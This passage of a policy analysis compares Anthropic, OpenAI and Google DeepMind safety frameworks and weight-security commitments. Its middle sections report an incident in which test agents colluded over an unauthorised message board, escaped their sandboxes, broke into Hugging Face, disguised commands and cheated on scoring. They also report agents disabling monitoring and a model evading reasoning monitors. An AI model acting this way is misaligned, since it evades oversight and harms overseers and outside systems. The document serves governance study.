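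The small number of employees makes a theft less likely but does not limit the harm, because one person who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. After the amendment, Anthropic could meet its standard without protecting the weights from the employees best placed to steal them. In that respect, the standard fell short of RAND's SL3, which is also meant to stop insiders.

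### The activation for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections the same month, when it released Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could no longer rule out the need, because Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at some tasks related to weapons and some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic also wanted to develop and refine the protections before it was sure that a model required them.

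Anthropic argued publicly that it was ready, mostly by listing each requirement with the measures that met it. The company had added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights now needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Anthropic also restricted which software could run on company devices. Security and related work occupied 5.2 percent of staff, just inside the expected range.

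The least conventional measure was a limit on the speed of outgoing data, like the one in the draft SL5 standard. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough over time to make it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. The company was also still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

Outsiders had some part in the judgement. Auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic held certificates under several general security standards, some of which required audits. It also hired experts to carry out simulated attacks, but did not publish the results. Readers of the report could see that Anthropic had done a great deal of work, but could not tell whether the controls would stop a well-funded criminal gang from stealing the weights.

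Anthropic announced the activation when it released Opus 4, after the model's weights were finished. It had put many of the controls in place earlier, but a compute gate would require proof that they worked before training produced a model that capable. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic never had to pause training under the policy.

### What version 3 removed and what it kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compared it with the old policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research blog of GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance. The old policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language and, with it, the implied promise to pause. It also removed the higher safety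 levels, including the ASL-4 security that Anthropic had named but never clearly defined.

Anthropic promised to keep or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals did. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thought its models' benefits justified their risks, with outside reviewers examining some of the reports. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not keep these more modest promises.

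Anthropic turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. The current version, 3.4 from July 2026, lists the company's own plans alongside these recommendations. The table below shows the parts about weight security.

| What the model could do | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | Security it recommends to all leading developers |
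|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse | "Roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress | Research into much stronger security, and central records of AI development that AI systems check for threats | "Roughly in line with RAND SL4", plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

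The gap is widest in the second row. If a model could do the work of one of the few hundred people able to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks every leading developer should probably be able to withstand most operations by states. But it promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3, which it did not design to stop a state that specifically targets it. Its recommendations on insiders also go much further than ASL-3. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic wants controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive.

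Anthropic set out its plans for closing the gap in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals it calls ambitious but achievable. The main security goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects into unconventional ways of resisting the world's best-resourced attackers. Another was to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. That would guard against some of the insiders the ASL-3 standard leaves out.

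In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched the research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Launching the projects is much easier than achieving the security they are meant to provide, so this early success is weak evidence about when Anthropic might reach SL4. The company will grade its own progress, and training will continue even if it misses a goal. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

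### The promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but they depend on what its competitors do. They also apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, those that reach the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help create new biological weapons would not trigger them unless it also reached that threshold.

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises that if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match their precautions, and will delay if it has to.

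Anthropic's current promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic fears this situation most, and it is also where keeping the old promise would have hurt the company most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in cases its promises do not cover. But it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies, since it would need strong evidence about other companies' protections, which those companies have good reason to keep secret.

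Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that adopts a clearly better protection at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay anything to do so. Williams and Freund nevertheless welcome this promise because it could encourage companies to compete on safety.

Anthropic revised or clarified its definition of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. In the current version, a company's models reach the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic had reasons for this choice, but it also determines when the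 company's promises to delay would apply.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

The central argument in Anthropic's policy is that the total risk from AI depends on every leading developer, so the world could still be dangerous even if one company kept its own models safe. If that company paused to improve its protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic argues that the careful company would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

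Whether this argument is right depends partly on how quickly others would overtake Anthropic and how much safer the world is with Anthropic in the lead, both of which are hard to measure. Anthropic also has a strong commercial interest in the conclusion, because it would lose customers during a long pause. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to check it.

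The argument's force for weight security also depends on whether one company is ahead. If several companies have equally capable models, a spy agency can steal from the least secure of them, so expensive defences at one company achieve little. But if one company is clearly ahead, its security matters a great deal, however careless its rivals are. Anthropic's remaining promises partly reflect this, since they call for a delay when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

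Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It had met ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but it thought later requirements might be impossible to meet without collective action, and it saw little interest in AI safety regulation in Washington. It cited RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible as an example. But the next standard in the old policy was ASL-4 security, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4. RAND expected SL4 to be costly but did not call it impossible. SL5 was still relevant, because Anthropic had warned that a model able to dramatically speed up AI progress might need more than ASL-4 security. But RAND's finding does not show that the company would have failed to meet the standard it was likely to face first.

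Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet. The company says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Another argument for withdrawal is that, as Williams and Freund explain, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold. Once it did, it would have had to adopt very costly protections or pause. Avoiding the declaration could have left the public with a misleading picture of the risk.

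Anthropic's own record shows why the worry is reasonable. It adopted ASL-3, which it could afford, without waiting for proof that a model needed it. In February 2026 it faced the harder question of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic decided that the model could not, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and nothing in this sequence proves that cost influenced its judgement, but outsiders cannot rule that out.

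The incentive does not show that Anthropic had to withdraw the pause, because it would be much weaker if someone outside the company decided whether a model had reached the threshold. It would also be weaker if the trigger were an amount of training compute, which leaves less room for judgement than a test of ability. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

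### What critics made of the change

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the new policy. They agree that the collective action problem is real, and they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. In their view, the company could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and then used its escape clause, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer the open withdrawal because, they argue, the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot.

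Version 3 does not remove that temptation. Anthropic may still defend going ahead by pointing to the risks that other developers create. If it does, it must compare its protections with theirs in the Risk Report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These duties are more detailed than the old escape clause's conditions. But Anthropic now starts from weaker protections than before, and it needs a reason to raise them rather than a reason to lower them.

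The withdrawal also has drawbacks that reports cannot make up for. Williams and Freund think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and it might have moved others to act. Williams and Freund do not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and defends going ahead. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks.

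Williams and Freund would have liked Anthropic to make more promises about matters it controls, such as minimum staffing or spending for the goals in its Roadmap. They also criticise its efforts to obtain regulation, which seem to them to lag behind its own reasoning. If only regulation can solve the collective action problem, they argue, Anthropic should be doing more to bring it about. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had earlier written the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments, has said that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

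Other critics were angry about how Anthropic had presented the old policy. Many people had taken the promise to pause as binding and, as Williams and Freund note, the company did not correct them. They had good reason to read it that way. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy in its opening summary as a commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate protections, while the escape clause was in a footnote near the end.

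Every version of the policy allowed the board to change it, so nobody could reasonably have thought it permanent. But Anthropic said in 2023 that most changes would be incremental, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. Someone who relied on that text would have expected the details to change, and had little warning that Anthropic might drop its promise to pause.

Anthropic withdrew the promise without using the escape clause, which would have meant claiming that a competitor had crossed a threshold without adequate protections. It said that the situation it feared, in which one company paused while less careful ones went ahead, had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The promise had not yet required Anthropic to pause. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, so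 the sentence adds no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

### From one company's rule to a rule for all

The promise did have an effect while the required safeguards were within reach. Anthropic says the promise encouraged it to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and led it to develop stronger ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. Nobody can know how much of this would have happened without the promise, but Anthropic's account is credible for ASL-3, because the company had described that standard in some detail, could afford to meet it, and expected to need it soon.

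The promise did much less to prepare Anthropic for ASL-4. In March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, the company dropped its general commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it reached the level below. It described abilities that would require ASL-4, but specified only that the security would have to protect against theft by states. Anthropic had estimated in 2023 that such protection would take years of planning. It could not do that planning around a standard it had not written, and by the time the threshold looked close, changing the policy was far quicker than building the defences.

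A rule that bound every leading developer would answer much of the collective action argument. Anthropic would have less to fear from a pause if its competitors had to meet the same conditions. Companies with weaker security would wait longer, however, and would have the most reason to oppose the rule. Developers not covered by the rule could still gain ground. The rule could also stop the companies from deciding the thresholds themselves.

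Strong security would take just as long to build under a common rule, so the pressure to relax the rule would remain. Anthropic's board changed its rule before the rule had stopped any training run. A legislature would probably act more slowly and more publicly, but the Anthropic case offers no evidence that it would resist the pressure for longer.

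## OpenAI's rule for safeguards during development, and the delayed release of Astra

OpenAI has a rule that can halt work on a model before anyone outside the company uses it. In February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, OpenAI kept this rule. Six months later, it first had reason to apply the rule, when tests suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might have crossed the rule's threshold.

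The rule is part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, which is about the same scale as Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. The framework sets two thresholds for each ability. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

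### What the two thresholds require

| Ability | High | Protections OpenAI requires at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Hacking | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
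| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

For models at the High capability level, OpenAI requires security controls during development, but safeguards against misuse can wait until release. OpenAI lists practices such as several layers of defence, strict limits on access, checks on suppliers and round-the-clock monitoring. It intends these controls to work against insiders as well as outsiders, but does not specify how strong an attacker they should stop. A company might therefore follow the whole list and still be able to keep out only a lone professional, not a criminal syndicate.

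OpenAI has no such list for Critical, and its rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A Critical model must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI wants extra protections even for a model it only forecasts will reach Critical.

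The Critical rule covers training, storage and internal use, unlike a release rule. Because it includes forecasts, it can also apply before the model is finished. In both respects it resembles a compute gate.

But under a compute gate, a developer would know the required protections in advance, and OpenAI had not written its Critical standard. Read literally, the framework's halt ends once OpenAI has specified the Critical protections, and OpenAI alone decides what they are. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, when Astra may have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising a revision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 text, objects that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

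### Who decides, and the exception for competitors

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

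Outsiders have a smaller role. OpenAI invites them to test a model or its safeguards if it thinks the release warrants testing and good testers are available. It requires regular third-party audits of its security controls, but further training does not depend on a good result. The status of the team behind this process is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

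OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases or develops a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old escape clause, which could apply when a competitor was only about to cross a threshold. They are still easier to meet when the competitor is careless. If the competitor has released a very dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI can more easily argue that it would add little to the risk, and it can be more protective than the competitor without doing much. OpenAI did not invoke this exception in its August and September statements about Astra.

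### The break-in at Hugging Face

A few weeks before the Astra decision, OpenAI lost control of models it was testing. In July 2026 it was measuring several models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. It ran the models as agents, which could use tools and work for long periods without human direction. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model was an internal research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High for hacking, was also involved.

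Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had designed the sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and, in these tests, apart from one another. Agents could install software from an internal server, which had limited internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers because they would have hidden what the models could do.

Agents left messages for one another on the internal server, then used previously unknown flaws in its software to reach the internet. There they found publicly exposed login credentials. They used these and other previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets.

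Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them had used the unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands. The disguising was on a small scale, but staff and auditors rely on such records to find out what a model has done.

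Many of the agents were working on tasks that had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI considers the search for solutions online a primary cause of the attack. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test was scored. Many already had the right answer by cheating but wrongly expected a second check on how they had obtained it, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

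According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. They also kept attacking OpenAI, and by 19 July they had administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI noticed unusual activity that day, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible.

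### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Agents began leaving notes on the server in May, and by the end of that month an internal team had seen both the notes and the agents' forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the server to communicate and to get further into the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were accessing the internet again a day later.

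Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs should have led to an earlier response, but says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board.

OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well against a different kind of attack.

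METR's account is only partly independent. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded OpenAI's own response and the later attack on its infrastructure, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its researchers spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The figures are therefore good estimates of the scale, but no outsider has checked whether OpenAI's repairs work.

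After the break-in, OpenAI shut down the internal research model and related models, and by 23 July it had reported that their weights were locked down. Six days later it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. A company has to know where every copy of its weights is to secure them, and OpenAI had missed one while looking for them.

A rule about release would not have covered the main model. The requirements for High don't clearly cover it either, because they call for safeguards against a misbehaving model before "large-scale internal deployment", and a company could argue that a test is not deployment. Yet tests of dangerous abilities need strong containment more than most internal work does. OpenAI had to remove the model's usual safeguards to learn how well it could hack, so the sandbox had to be strong enough to contain a very capable hacker before OpenAI knew how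 capable the model was.

### From the August warning to the September release

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It said it was introducing encryption and better protection for the weights, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

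OpenAI said that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack, which is consistent with its technical report. However, another model from the Astra family took part in the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running that model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

After the break-in, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of other jobs were waiting to be moved to more secure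 systems, starting with safety research.

Under the new arrangements, monitors check every step of such training for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and they cover all use of Astra with tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

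OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical, making it the company's first model to reach that level. Working with experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

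By then OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some attempts still got past its refusals, OpenAI also relies on classifiers and on monitoring suspicious accounts. It gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

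OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what had happened in July. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A week later, OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

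OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra, its most capable model, with heavier monitoring, but these results are evidence that this kind of monitoring was becoming less dependable.

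### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not stop it, continuing smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls throughout August. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when the rule applied. OpenAI did not classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, and by then it had defined new security requirements, so it can argue that it specified its protections before the rule would have required it to halt.

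That reading would make the rule much weaker than it looks. A company could keep developing a model for as long as it was unsure whether the model was Critical, then announce the classification and the adequate safeguards on the same day. However, OpenAI paused non-compliant work the day after it reached its preliminary conclusion, because Astra might be Critical. It published descriptions of its new measures but no Critical standard for outsiders to compare them with. Outsiders also can't tell whether the strengthened weight protection would stop a criminal gang or an intelligence agency.

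The case is also weak evidence that a capability threshold alone will stop training. OpenAI began the two-week pause because of the break-in, before it had announced any concern about Astra's capability level. According to Fortune (2026), it later told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Because the two causes came so close together, nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have paused if its agents had stayed in their sandboxes.

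Still, OpenAI did delay valuable training runs until it had better protections, which Anthropic never had to do under its old policy. OpenAI could build the missing protections in weeks. A standard that required new buildings or chips would have delayed training for years, and OpenAI has not faced that choice. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later post in which the company said the pause had hurt its competitive position and called for shared rules for all leading developers.

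A compute gate would also have required stronger protection for Astra's weights before training, whereas OpenAI added it after tests of a working model had caused concern. Anyone who had stolen a checkpoint in July would have had much of what made Astra dangerous, without any of the safeguards OpenAI added in August.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

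Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The orders would probably matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties, unless the court counts a very large number of violations.

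*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI had called it unprecedented. Both descriptions are partly right, because nobody had reported an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents before, but OpenAI's own agents had been misusing the same server for two months, and some of its staff knew.

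OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Both came after the attack, but the lawsuit is largely about what OpenAI did before it. Bonta also cites a more recent problem, which OpenAI reported in October, that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

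Two days after Bonta sued, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. That is a useful improvement, but the problem in June was that nobody gave the instruction.

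The court has not ruled on any of the allegations. If it accepts the nuisance claim, a developer could be liable for how it trains and tests a model, even one it never releases. That would give companies a reason to prepare protections earlier. However, a court normally acts after something has gone wrong, whereas a compute gate would apply before a training run begins.

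## Google DeepMind's pairing of capability levels with security levels

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommends in advance a security level on or near RAND's scale for each ability that the company thinks could lead to severe harm. No other leading developer matches abilities to security levels so explicitly. OpenAI, for example, lists security controls without naming the attackers they should stop, and it worked out what protection Astra needed after tests had already given cause for concern.

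Google calls these abilities critical capability levels. It defines each as the minimum a model would need to be able to do to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it gives no figure for severe harm. The current version of its framework, 3.1, contains five critical levels. It dates from April 2026 and was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

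| Risk | What the model can do | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Defences are hard to build, but the people it helps most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Hacking | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale | 2+ | States may want it, but automated defences and social adaptation can limit the damage |
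| Manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm on a severe scale | 2+ | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
| AI research: acceleration | Has been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could go on to build more powerful models, though the weights are only part of the system |
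| AI research: automation | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief could reach far more powerful AI in a short time |

Google added level 2+ to RAND's scale. It starts from level 2, which should stop a lone professional attacker, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. Google's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a team that works only on insider threats, and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries. Level 3 would add measures to prevent anyone from reaching the weights alone.

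Google adopts RAND's aims for each level but not its lists of measures. This is a fair use of the scale, because RAND had warned against treating those lists as a compliance regime. But it leaves outsiders with no fixed list for checking whether Google has reached level 3, and RAND never wrote a list for level 2+.

### Why a model that does AI research needs stronger security

Most stolen models can do only as much damage as their own capabilities allow, but one that can do AI research could help the thief build a better model. With enough chips, the thief might soon have abilities well beyond everything else in Google's table. Google thinks this could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence. It accepts lighter security for hacking and manipulation partly because society would have time to adapt, and rapid AI progress could leave too little time for that.

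Google recommends only level 3 for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from many models built into a company's working methods, so someone who stole the weights alone would get less of the benefit. Anthropic is more cautious here and recommends security roughly equal to SL4 once a model dramatically speeds up AI progress.

The case for security level 2+ is weaker for weapons than for manipulation. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from a model that could help with weapons could not carry out the kind of theft RAND expects from criminal syndicates. But a syndicate could steal the weights and sell them to those people or publish them, and Google itself says that a leak could be highly damaging.

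Google's reasoning about hacking also looks weaker since OpenAI's experience with Astra. A Google model with Astra's abilities would probably reach the capability level for hacking. Google would then recommend security not meant to stop a state, while acknowledging that states might want the model.

A model reaches the acceleration level only if it "has been used" to speed up AI development, so Google can confirm the level only after months of use, during which a thief could have taken the weights. Google can act earlier on a warning, and it says it may consider its own research progress as well as test results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the company's most powerful model, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. If that is right, the model did not yet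 require level 3 security.

### A recommendation that also covers training

Google sets different conditions for training, internal use and release. A model that reaches one of the misuse levels (weapons, hacking or manipulation) needs safeguards against misuse only before its release outside Google, but its weights need adequate security even for further development. G42 makes the same distinction.

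For the AI research levels, Google also requires safeguards before high-risk internal uses, such as having the model automate AI research or build the company's own security systems. It does not require extra safeguards when employees use a model that has reached a misuse level, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient. This leaves the gap before release described earlier.

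Google's written policy makes further training of a dangerous model depend on weight security, but the company can meet this condition without reaching the security level in its table. It can judge its security adequate on other grounds, such as matching or exceeding what other developers apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Two companies could use the comparison with other developers to justify weak security by each citing the other's. Google only has to match other developers, while OpenAI has to exceed them under its exception for competitors. Google also does not promise to tell the public, as OpenAI does. It "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

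The levels in the table are recommendations to the whole industry. Google says that adopting such measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It repeats the point beside level 4, which it says the whole field must adopt. Anthropic gave a similar argument for withdrawing its promise to pause. Both arguments are much weaker when one company is clearly ahead.

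### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Google DeepMind was firmer about stopping in the first version of its framework, published in May 2024, than in later ones. It described a range of possible protections without assigning one to each capability. But it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before the protections were ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or add measures such as more precise tests.

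Version 2.0, in February 2025, was the first to recommend a security level for each critical capability level. Google said when announcing the change that this would help identify where the strongest efforts against theft were needed. In the same version, Google DeepMind changed the hold on development to something that a response plan "may involve". Version 3.1 does not mention such a hold. Over two years, Google gave more detail about the security it thinks a model should have, but became less specific about what it will do if that security is missing.

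The latest changes are mostly improvements. Version 3.0, from September 2025, added manipulation to the critical capability levels. It introduced Google DeepMind's conditions for accepting a model's risk with "for example", which made them look like illustrations. Version 3.1 drops those words, so the conditions now read as requirements, although the alternatives to the recommended security remain. Google DeepMind also raised its recommended security level for the misuse capability levels from 2 to 2+.

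Version 3.1 also introduced two tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One concerns weapons, and the other covers a model that is aware enough of its situation, and able enough to get around basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google recommends no particular security level for either. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the earlier warnings these levels provide but finds the definition of the second notably vague. The reviewer also notes that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm.

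### How a hacking model moves from test to decision

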